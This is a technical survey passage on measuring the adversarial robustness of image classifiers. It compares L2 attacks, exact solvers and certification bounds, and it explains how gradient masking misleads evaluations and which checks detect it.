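| PDGD, Adversarial Library | 97.9 | 96.8 | 97.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 91.7 |
| FMN, authors' code | 97.6 | 96.4 | 93.9 | 74.7 | 83.7 | 89.3 |
| ALMA, Adversarial Library | 98.9 | 98.4 | 62.5 | 82.8 | 37.6 | 76.0 |
| FAB, Adversarial Library | 96.9 | 95.6 | 97.4 | 86.1 | 1.2 | 75.4 |

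Foolbox's DDN has the same mean score as APGD and does better on the provable network, so Foolbox users lose less than the list of missing attacks suggests. The two attacks differ most clearly on the k-winners-take-all network, where DDN scored 83.2% and APGD scored about ten points higher.

APGD, or Auto-PGD, is a fixed-budget attack by Croce and Hein, who also designed FAB. Ordinary projected gradient descent keeps the same step size throughout a run. *SDM* (2026), which presents a newer attack, notes that this is not the best choice. Long steps make fast progress but overshoot near the end, while short ones may not get far enough. APGD starts with long steps and shortens them when the loss stops improving. It also uses momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous one.

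APGD can use the cross-entropy loss or a loss called the difference of logits ratio:

(f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin m(x), and the attack tries to lower the ratio. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the network far more confident but leaves the ratio at 0.5. Extreme confidence alone therefore cannot shrink this loss's gradient to almost nothing, as it can with cross-entropy.

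The standard test package AutoAttack contains both kinds. According to *NERO-Net* (2026), a paper on designing robust networks, one of its four attacks is APGD with cross-entropy and another is a targeted APGD with a version of the ratio. (The other two are FAB and Square, an attack that uses no gradients.)

Like Carlini–Wagner, ALMA penalises correct classification, but it adjusts the penalty's weight as it runs. This avoids the outer search, which uses many queries. ALMA had the best or joint-best score on the undefended and generated-data networks, but did poorly on the calibrated and k-winners-take-all ones.

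Cinà and colleagues classify attacks by their loss, starting point, gradient rule, optimiser and step-size schedule. DDN, FMN and APGD all normalise the gradient for L2, so its size does not set the step length, and all take shorter steps later in the run. The Basic Iterative Method does not shorten its steps within a run, but its step size is a fixed share of ε, so the steps get shorter when the benchmark's search lowers ε. The top attacks use different losses, since DDN uses cross-entropy and FMN uses the margin.

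### Newer L2 attacks

AttackBench was intended to have a growing ranking, but its home page lists 102 implementations of 20 attacks, the same totals as in the paper. The newer *AttackBenchLib* adds SuperDeepFool, which the original comparison did not include.

Scionis and colleagues introduced another L2 attack, APGD_min, in July 2026. It turns APGD into a minimum-norm attack, so one run gives a distance without a budget search. It estimates the first radius from the margin and the gradient, as FMN does. After a success it shrinks the radius towards the smallest perturbation found so far, and otherwise it expands it. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack also halves the step size and returns to the closest adversarial image.

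They then used the optimality score to choose combinations of attacks. They started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack raised the average score most per extra pass. With 4,000 passes per image, the L2 combination used 1,000 for ALMA, 1,400 for PDGD and 1,600 for APGD_min. The PDGD and APGD_min totals include random restarts.

The method selected neither DDN nor FMN, although both were available. They may still be strong on their own, because an attack adds little to a combination if the others already find equally small perturbations on the same images. ALMA has an uneven record but can be more useful in a combination, where its failures only add computing time.

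The largest improvement over AutoAttack was on a hardened ImageNet network at an L2 budget of 3.0. AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified, the 4,000-pass combination 16.8% and a 12,000-pass version 15.5%. AutoAttack averaged only about 2,200 passes per image there because it stops attacking an image once it has fooled the network. On the 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues had not used to choose the attacks, robust accuracy was an average of 1.5 percentage points lower under the 12,000-pass combination than under AutoAttack.

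## How far the estimates lie from the true minimum

To detect an error that all the attacks in AttackBench share, one needs the true distance ρ(x), which exact solvers can compute for small networks. On such networks, a varied set of attacks comes within a few percent of the true minimum in the L-infinity norm, but there is less evidence for L2, and it is less reassuring.

### Computing an exact distance

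Exact methods work on piecewise linear networks. In a ReLU network, the most common kind, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if z is positive (the neuron is on) or 0 otherwise (the neuron is off). If the set of neurons that are on is fixed, every logit is a linear function of the input.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe this choice with whole-number variables. Suppose a neuron's sum z can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Its output y must satisfy

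y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

The constraints force y to equal 0 when a = 0 and z when a = 1. The solver, MIPVerify, minimises the sum of the squared pixel changes subject to these constraints for every neuron. It also keeps the pixels valid and requires some wrong class to have a logit at least as high as the true class's. The minimum is ρ(x)².

GeoCert (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) searches the same on/off patterns geometrically. Each pattern holds in a region of input space with flat faces. GeoCert starts in the region that contains x and lists that region's faces with their distances from x. It then repeatedly takes the nearest face from the list. If that face is part of the decision boundary, its distance is ρ(x), because the search has already covered everything closer. Otherwise GeoCert enters the region on the other side and adds that region's faces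 to the list. If the user stops the search early, the distance reached is a lower bound on ρ(x).

### Why exact methods do not scale

A network with h hidden neurons can have up to 2ʰ on/off patterns. Solvers rule out most of them without trying each one, but no known method does so efficiently for every network. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial perturbation within a given budget is NP-complete under both the L2 and L-infinity norms. They built a ReLU network that computes a logical formula, so attacking the network means finding inputs that make the formula true. A method that is fast for every network would therefore also quickly solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

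This is a worst-case result, and the solver can be much faster on real networks. If it can show that a neuron stays on, or stays off, for every allowed input, it needs no integer variable for that neuron. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The solver took 3.5 seconds on the network trained for provable robustness, where about 121 neurons per image could switch, and 136 seconds on the one trained on adversarial examples, where 546 could.

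They also handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, reaching the time limit on only 0.31% of the images. But this network misclassified 73% of unperturbed images, and the solver only had to check one small perturbation budget. Finding the minimum distance is harder because more neurons can switch on or off within a larger search area.

The L2 results from Jordan and colleagues are for much smaller networks, which distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. On a network with 40 hidden neurons, GeoCert took 22 seconds per image and the mixed-integer solver took 6. On another network, with 60 hidden neurons and trained by a different method, neither finished within five minutes.

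### Seven attacks against an exact solver

The largest comparison with exact distances, by Marro and Lombardi, covers only the L-infinity norm. They used 2,241 images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three small network designs in three ways, giving nine networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks on each image and compared the results with the exact distance from MIPVerify.

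They took the Brendel–Bethge attack and DeepFool from Foolbox, and the other attacks from another library or their own code. The table shows how much each attack's average distance exceeded the true minimum with the settings they chose for accuracy.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
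| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Smallest result of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

(The Basic Iterative Method succeeded on only 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.)

Taking the smallest perturbation found by any attack for each image cut the error to well under half that of the best single attack. With faster settings, the combined error was 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10. Dropping the single-step attack and random noise left these average errors unchanged to two decimal places. With the accurate settings, dropping Brendel–Bethge raised the MNIST error from 4.1% to 6.8%. Even on CIFAR-10, where Brendel–Bethge performed very poorly on its own, including it lowered the combined error slightly.

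The attack's 509% error is probably due to its settings. The version meant to be accurate took 5,000 steps, but its learning rate of 0.00001 probably made each step far too short for the extra steps to help. With only 200 steps and a learning rate a hundred times larger, the error fell to 51%.

The combined estimates also followed the true distances closely. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line to predict the exact distance using the attack distance, and the average R² was between 0.990 and 0.998 (1 is a perfect fit). They argue that an attack that always overestimated by 10% would be as good as an exact solver for many purposes, because one could correct its results.

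A cautious version of this correction fits a line that only 1% of the true distances should fall below. On images left out of the fit, the share below the line was between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 tests, and about 4% in the other. This works well, but fitting the line requires exact distances from the same network. Nobody has these for large networks, where the correction would be most useful.

The averages leave out images for which MIPVerify did not find the exact minimum. These made up about 12% of cases for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and more than 40% for two of the CIFAR-10 networks. If the attacks also do worse on these images, their true average error is higher.

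Tjeng and colleagues found larger errors for projected gradient descent on its own. On a hardened MNIST network with an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the attack left 61% of the digits correctly classified, while an optimal attack would have left 51%. It missed most often when the smallest adversarial perturbation was only just within the budget. This is a problem for estimating distances because a search for the smallest successful budget has to test budgets just above the size of that perturbation.

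The attacks and exact solutions from Marro and Lombardi are available as a dataset called UG100. Researchers can use it to compare a new attack with the true minimum without running the solver again, though only for these small networks and this norm.

### The evidence for L2

On networks small enough for GeoCert, the Carlini–Wagner attack did much worse in L2 than the combined attacks did in L-infinity. Jordan and colleagues report that the exact distances were on average 31.6% smaller than the attack's, so the attack's average was about 46% too large. They give this number in a caption to example images, without the attack's settings, so a longer or better-tuned run might have done better.

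For larger networks, the best check on an estimate is a stronger attack. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) searches the network's linear regions at random instead of in order. The attack starts from training images of other classes and moves each one to the decision boundary. It then picks a random point near the closest boundary point found so far, usually on the side facing the original image, and looks for the smallest adversarial perturbation within that point's region. If this perturbation is smaller than the current one, the search continues from there.

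Solving every region would give the exact minimum, but the attack tries only 400 or 500 regions per starting image, so its result is still an upper bound. The attack is called "gradient-free" because it does not follow the gradient of a loss, though it uses the network's derivatives to describe each region.

Results for two hardened MNIST networks show how wrong the estimates from established L2 attacks can be. One network, Madry's, was trained against L-infinity perturbations, and the other against L2 perturbations. The table gives the percentage of 500 digits still classified correctly at each L2 budget.

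| Attack | Madry's, ε = 1.5 | Madry's, ε = 2 | Madry's, ε = 2.5 | L2-trained, ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, one start | 88.6 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 46.8 |
| Projected gradient descent, 10,000 starts | 74.8 | 53.6 | 24.8 | 36.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 10,000 steps | 77.4 | 65.2 | 55.2 | 46.6 |
| DeepFool | 93.2 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 67.4 |
| Linear-region attack | 25.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 41.6 |

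The Carlini–Wagner attack gives a median distance above 2.5 for Madry's network. The linear-region attack gives one below 1.5, so the Carlini–Wagner median is at least two-thirds too large. The linear-region result is consistent with the median of 1.15 that the Brendel–Bethge attack gives for this network.

Errors this large are not typical. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the results of Carlini–Wagner and the linear-region attack never differed by more than one percentage point at the budgets tested. Agreement between such different searches is encouraging, but it does not prove that either is close to the minimum.

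The new attack took Croce and colleagues 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, compared with 55 hours for Carlini–Wagner with 100,000 steps and less than a minute for DeepFool.

### Lower bounds from certification

While attacks limit ρ(x) from above, certification limits it from below by proving that no adversarial perturbation exists within some distance. The simplest method uses a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how fast the margin m can change per unit of L2 distance. If the margin starts at m(x) and cannot fall faster than K, then

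ρ(x) ≥ m(x)/K.

DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary between two classes by dividing the difference in their scores by the slope of that difference at the current point. Dividing by the steepest slope anywhere instead gives a guaranteed lower bound on the distance.

In the two-pixel example with the curved boundary, the margin starts at 1 and its slope is at most 2.69 for any valid image, so the smallest perturbation must be at least 0.371 long. GradientAttack found a perturbation of length 0.785, and the true distance, 0.690, lies between this and the lower bound. Considering only images near the original raises the lower bound to 0.536, because the slope within that distance is at most about 1.863 and the margin cannot reach zero there.

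Over a whole test set, true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack, which *LiST* (2026) states as a formula. If, at a given perturbation budget, certification proves 60% of images safe and attacks leave 65% correctly classified, only 5% of images remain undecided.

The gap is often much wider. For the two small networks in their main test, Jordan and colleagues compared exact L2 distances with lower bounds from Fast-Lip, a quick certification method from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). The bounds averaged 1.29 and 1.32, about 18% below the exact averages of 1.56 and 1.61. Tjeng and colleagues found L-infinity cases in which the best lower bound was less than half the true distance.

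### How large a network can be

Verification methods that scale well for L-infinity can give very loose bounds for L2. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard methods replace the L2 ball with the smallest box that contains it. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 entries, the corners of that box are about 55 times as far from the image as the edge of the ball, so the method has to rule out perturbations far larger than the budget. Semidefinite programming handles the ball directly and gives tighter bounds, but it is too slow for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

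Chiu and colleagues combined the two approaches and tested the combined method on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The method proved 63.5% of the images safe, in about 73 seconds per image. Three leading box-based methods proved 2.5 to 6% safe, and multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers proved 47.5% safe.

Much larger networks can be certified if the developer designs them for it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built image classifiers with one to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, and the logits from one prediction are enough to compute an L2 distance within which that prediction is guaranteed not to change. This doesn't help with ordinary networks, for which multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives a very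 loose bound.

All of these are lower bounds. Exact L2 distances still cannot be computed for an ordinary image network, and even small fully connected networks are hard enough to be useful tests for solvers. *FormuEvo* (2026), which uses language models to search for faster formulations of mixed-integer problems, includes finding the smallest L1 adversarial perturbation for such a network among its test problems.

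### Does the error matter for ranking models?

If an attack overestimated every distance by 10%, the model with the larger true median would still have the larger measured median. But a ranking at a fixed budget could change. The measured robust accuracy at ε = 1.1 would equal the true robust accuracy at ε = 1, so two models whose accuracy curves cross between those budgets would be ranked in the wrong order at ε = 1.1.

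A bigger problem is that the error varies between models. Marro and Lombardi found that the combined attacks with accurate settings overestimated the average distance by 1.5% on one MNIST network and 8.8% on another. If two models had errors that different, the less robust one could appear more robust whenever the true averages differed by less than about 7%. That limit is tolerable for many comparisons, but it comes from a varied set of attacks on small networks in L-infinity.

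Even a large difference in robust accuracy between two networks can be misleading if it is measured with a single L2 attack. At a budget of 2.5, the Carlini–Wagner attack gave 55.2% for Madry's MNIST network and 46.6% for the L2-trained one. The linear-region attack reversed the order, with 0.4% for Madry's network and 41.6% for the other. DeepFool and projected gradient descent with one start also wrongly put Madry's network ahead, while projected gradient descent with 10,000 starts gave the correct order.

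Even these results do not prove which network is more robust, because a better attack might reduce the L2-trained network's accuracy to zero. A lower bound could settle the question. The linear-region attack left only two of the 500 digits correctly classified on Madry's network, so proving three of the 500 safe on the L2-trained network would be enough.

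## Models that hide their gradients

A model masks its gradients if they give an attack no useful direction even though small adversarial perturbations exist. The attack then returns large perturbations or none, and the model looks robust. Some developers mask gradients on purpose, but masking often happens by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients.

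### How a gradient stops being useful

Saturation is the simplest cause of hidden gradients. A sigmoid neuron outputs σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Once z passes about 17, σ(z) rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the computed slope is exactly zero. If every path from the input to the loss runs through such neurons, the whole input gradient is zero. A single-step attack then leaves the image unchanged and reports failure at any budget. So does an iterative attack that starts at the original image, because it gets the same zero gradient at every step. Dividing the gradient by its length lets an attack use a tiny gradient, but it doesn't help when the gradient is zero.

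Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. If each of 50 passes halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

Non-differentiable steps, such as rounding every pixel to black or white, also stop both kinds of attack. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. The usual fix, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), keeps the real step for predictions but computes gradients with the derivative of a similar smooth function, often one that leaves its input unchanged. Schott and colleagues used a version of BPDA to attack a digit classifier that rounds its inputs, and the Basic Iterative Method gave a median L2 distance of 1.0. When they instead estimated gradients by changing one pixel at a time,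 the same attack failed on about half the digits, probably because most small changes do not take a pixel across the threshold.

Some models add random noise before each prediction. A single-step attack follows the gradient for one random draw, which may be wrong for the next. An iterative attack gets a new draw at every step, so part of the noise cancels out. It usually finds a shorter distance than the single-step attack, but one still longer than the true minimum. Averaging the gradient over many draws at each step, called expectation over transformation (EOT), removes more of the noise.

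Randomness can also make the estimated distance too short. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) evaluates a randomised classifier that mislabelled unperturbed images 5 to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, 100 predictions on the same image give a 99.4% chance of at least one wrong label, so an attack that keeps its closest success could record a distance near zero. On such a model, a perturbation should count as adversarial only if it changes the label in most repeated predictions.

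The last cause is a rough loss surface. Suppose that the margin at distance t from the image, along some line, is

m(t) = 1 − t + 0.01 sin(1000t).

The sine term moves the boundary by at most 0.01 from t = 1, but the slope is −1 + 10 cos(1000t), which ranges from −11 to 9. The slope is 9 at the image itself, so a single-step attack moves away from the boundary and fails. An iterative attack moves in the right direction at about 53% of points. If its steps land on the ripples at random, 100 steps of length 0.05 bring it only about 0.3 closer on average. It would report a failure, or a success at a larger perturbation budget than necessary. DeepFool divides the margin by the slope, so its step is far too short where the slope is −11 and far too long where the slope is close to zero.

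### A saturated network with zero gradients

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks to keep their neurons saturated, an idea they took from how nerve cells process signals. They reported that these networks resisted gradient attacks on MNIST, including iterative ones. The next month, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained similar three-layer networks and traced the apparent robustness to numerical limits in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. The table gives the accuracy of Brendel and Bethge's networks.

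| | Sigmoid, ordinary | Sigmoid, saturated | ReLU, ordinary | ReLU, saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 2.5% | 96.6% | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| Same attack, repaired gradients | not run | 1.7% | not run | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the others were about 10¹⁶ times smaller than in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so the attack changed nothing. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining 2.1%. Images that the attack changed therefore account for at most 0.8 percentage points of the 96.6% accuracy.

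Brendel and Bethge repaired the gradients by lowering the gain of the sigmoids, the factor that multiplies their inputs. A sigmoid with an input of 4,000 has an output of 1 and a slope of zero. With a gain of 0.001, the input becomes 4, where the output is still 0.98 but the sigmoid's slope is about 0.018. They computed the gradient on this modified copy, took the usual single step, and gave the resulting image to the original network. For the ReLU network, they scaled down the last layer's outputs instead. Foolbox's original wrapper for combining one model's predictions with another's gradients suits this kind of attack.

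One attack step was enough once the gradient had been repaired. Without the repair, an iterative attack starting from the original image would not have moved for 97.9% of the inputs. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original defence's code, so they could not be certain that Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks had the same problem.

### A digit classifier with no simple gradient

Schott and colleagues' own MNIST model, analysis by synthesis (ABS), has a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches for the settings that make each generative model fit the image best, then picks the digit whose model fits best. The search tries 8,000 random settings per digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps, so an attack cannot easily compute how the result depends on the pixels. A binary version first rounds every pixel to black or white.

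The researchers therefore estimated input gradients numerically, changing one pixel at a time and recording how the loss changed. This takes at least 784 predictions per gradient. They also ran attacks that need no gradients from the model. One of these, the Pointwise Attack, adds black and white dots until the label changes, then resets as many pixels as it can.

Latent Descent is another attack, built specifically for ABS. It finds the wrong digit that best explains the current image, moves the image 1% of the way towards that digit's reconstruction, and repeats this until the label changes. Binary searches then shorten the perturbation. The table gives median L2 distances and includes the network hardened by Madry's team for comparison.

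| Attack | ABS | Binary ABS | Madry's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 10.9 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Pointwise Attack | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Perturbations made on another network | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Fast gradient method, estimated gradients | 3.5 | 1.9 | infinite |
| Basic Iterative Method, estimated gradients | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Latent Descent | 2.7 | 2.6 | not run |
| Boundary Attack | 2.6 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
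| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 2.4 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Smallest result for each image | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The attack built for ABS came only third on that model. The Boundary Attack came second on ABS and first on Madry's network, but it did worse than random noise on the binary model, probably because it relies on small moves that rarely take a pixel across the rounding threshold. Using it as the only gradient-free check would have given a distance of 6.0 for the binary model, whose typical distance is at most 1.3.

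Taking the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image lowered the ABS median only from 2.4 to 2.3. With perturbations limited to a size of 1.5, each attack alone left at least 83% of the digits correctly classified, and the combined attacks left 80%.

On Madry's network, attacks found smaller adversarial perturbations with crude estimates of the gradient than with the exact gradient. The median perturbation fell from 9.0 to 5.1 for DeepFool and from 4.8 to 3.4 for the Basic Iterative Method. This suggests that the exact gradients did not point towards the nearest boundary.

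It is unclear how close 2.3 is to the true median distance. Schott and colleagues estimated a lower bound of 0.69 on the mean distance for ABS, which is far below 2.3 even allowing for the difference between a mean and a median. The bound is not quite proven, because it assumes that the search for the best reconstruction found the global optimum.

### The k-winners-take-all network

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) describes networks designed to destroy the gradient. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, with k typically 10 or 20% of the layer's size. If k = 2, a layer that computes (5, 3.00, 2.99, 1) passes on (5, 3.00, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.01, the layer passes on (5, 0, 3.01, 0) instead, and the outputs of all later layers can change abruptly.

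Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin of a network that hides its gradients along a random direction. The margin jumped repeatedly as pixels changed by less than 0.1% of their range, and stayed roughly constant between jumps. The gradient therefore describes only one small plateau, not the jumps around it.

Foolbox's DeepFool scored 0.9% on the k-winners network in AttackBench, even though it fooled the network on every image. A score so close to zero means that almost every perturbation was at least about as long as the largest of the best known distances. The slope is small on a plateau, so DeepFool's linear estimate probably puts the boundary very far away. The attack jumps there, finds a wrong label and stops. FAB also relies on a linear estimate, and Cinà and colleagues measured similar scores for its original code, 1.4% in L2 and 0.8% in L-infinity.

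DDN scored 83.2% on the same network. Its step length does not depend on the size of the gradient, and it shortens the perturbation whenever the network misclassifies the input, so it can use misclassified points that it reaches partly by chance. But AttackBench includes no gradient-free attacks, so the distances DDN found could still be far too large if masked gradients kept every attack in the benchmark from finding smaller perturbations.

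Results in the L-infinity norm suggest that this is a real risk. At a budget of 0.031, Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinarily trained k-winners network and 50.7% for one trained on attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues used Foolbox to lower these to 0% and 0.16%. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image, or two million gradients per image, compared with about 1,000 in AttackBench. In the example with the sine term, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cancels almost all of the ripples and leaves a slope of −1, which leads straight to the boundary.

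The k-winners layers even undid the benefit of adversarial training. In Xiao and colleagues' own tests, a network with the same training but ordinary ReLU layers kept 43.6% accuracy.

### Checks on a finished evaluation

An attack's success rate must reach 100% if the L2 budget is large enough. No pixel is more than 0.5 from mid-grey, so a budget of √N/2, where N is the number of input values, is enough to turn any image into the same grey square. That is 14 for MNIST and 27.7 for CIFAR-10. At this budget, a deterministic classifier can stay correct on at most about a tenth of a balanced ten-class test set, so an attack that leaves more images correctly classified has failed. With a budget of √N, every valid image is within reach, so the attack should always succeed. This check immediately detects the failure on the saturated network, but it misses DeepFool's failure on the k-winners network,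 where success was 100% but the distances were useless.

An iterative attack should also do at least as well as a single-step one, because it could always take the same single step. DeepFool fails this check on the k-winners network, where it scored far below the fast gradient method. The check is not enough by itself, because both kinds of attack fail equally when the gradient is zero, as in the saturated network.

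If a gradient-free attack finds smaller perturbations than a gradient-based one, the model's gradients are probably misleading. The Boundary Attack's result on Madry's network is a clear example. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that when a model has high accuracy under gradient-based attacks but only moderate accuracy under gradient-free ones, its robustness is partly real and partly due to gradient masking.

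The k-winners network passed this check in its original evaluation only because the gradient-free attack was weak. Xiao and colleagues used perturbations made on other networks, which left 62.6% of images correctly classified, compared with 13.3% under projected gradient descent. Tramèr and colleagues point out that transferred perturbations often work poorly, and that attacks which query the model directly would have been a better test.

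A model can pass all of these checks and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* against treating a common list of five signs as conclusive, because some masked models show none of the usual signs.

### Warning signs during the attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) looks for problems in the attack's path as well as its final result. It defines six indicators, each with a suggested fix.

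| Problem | How to detect it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or causes an error | Replace the derivative of the faulty step |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient over noise |
| Discarded success | The last point has the right label but an earlier one did not | Keep the best point |
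| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or longer steps |
| Failed transfer | The perturbation fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack a closer substitute |
| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even with no size limit | Change the loss |

The user checks a few images for missing gradients and an unstable loss before the full run, since either problem would make the run pointless. A sound evaluation of an ordinary network triggered none of the six.

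Foolbox's projected gradient descent could discard successful adversarial examples because it returned the last point of the path instead of the best one, as did the versions in CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. This happened for 23% of the images on the k-winners network. After Pintor and colleagues kept the best points, averaged the gradients and added steps, the network's L-infinity robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9%. The developers of an ensemble had tested it with only ten steps, and using 100 lowered its L-infinity robust accuracy from 48% to 0%.

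An attack's failure is harder to interpret when the perturbation size has no limit. Such failures occurred on all six recent robust models that the researchers examined, and they call those evaluations unreliable. That judgment may be too strong for small budgets, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search well near it. One of the six models came from Carmon and colleagues, and in the FMN paper four quite different L2 attacks agreed to within about 7% on a CIFAR-10 network from the same group.

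### Planting an adversarial perturbation

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test whether the attack can find adversarial perturbations that are known to exist. They keep all of the model's layers except the last. Around a test image, they draw random points well inside the ball of radius ε and others on its surface, then train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. The points on the surface are then adversarial by construction. If the original attack cannot find any adversarial perturbation within ε on this modified model, its failures on the real model are little evidence of robustness.

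The test also includes trying about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random guessing often succeeds, the test is too easy to be informative. The new layer's outputs are given the same range as the original logits so that problems such as saturation carry over to the test.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. All 13 evaluations used the L-infinity distance, but the test works with any distance. A minimum-norm attack would pass if it returned a perturbation no longer than ε. The test is difficult to apply to models like ABS, which compare likelihoods and have no final linear layer to replace.

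### Adapting the attack

Once a check fails, the attack usually has to change to suit the model. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, although the developers had already tested nearly all of them with adapted attacks. No single method worked on all 13. The successful attacks were mostly ordinary gradient descent with a better loss, and simpler than those in the original papers.

One defence compared an input's logits with and without added noise and rejected inputs whose logits changed too much. It caught Carlini–Wagner perturbations because they end close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. It also caught projected gradient descent because that attack made the classifier unusually confident in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the logits of an ordinary image from another class. With noise averaging added, their attack fooled the classifier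 every time and was never detected. On a model with a detector, the relevant distance is therefore the size of the smallest perturbation that both changes the label and avoids rejection.

In the 2025 version of AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues report attack success with no limit on perturbation size and recommend combining attacks. But Scionis and colleagues' 2026 L2 combination uses only gradient attacks. For a model that may mask its gradients, a user should add at least one strong attack that queries the model without using gradients, and one that averages gradients over noise.
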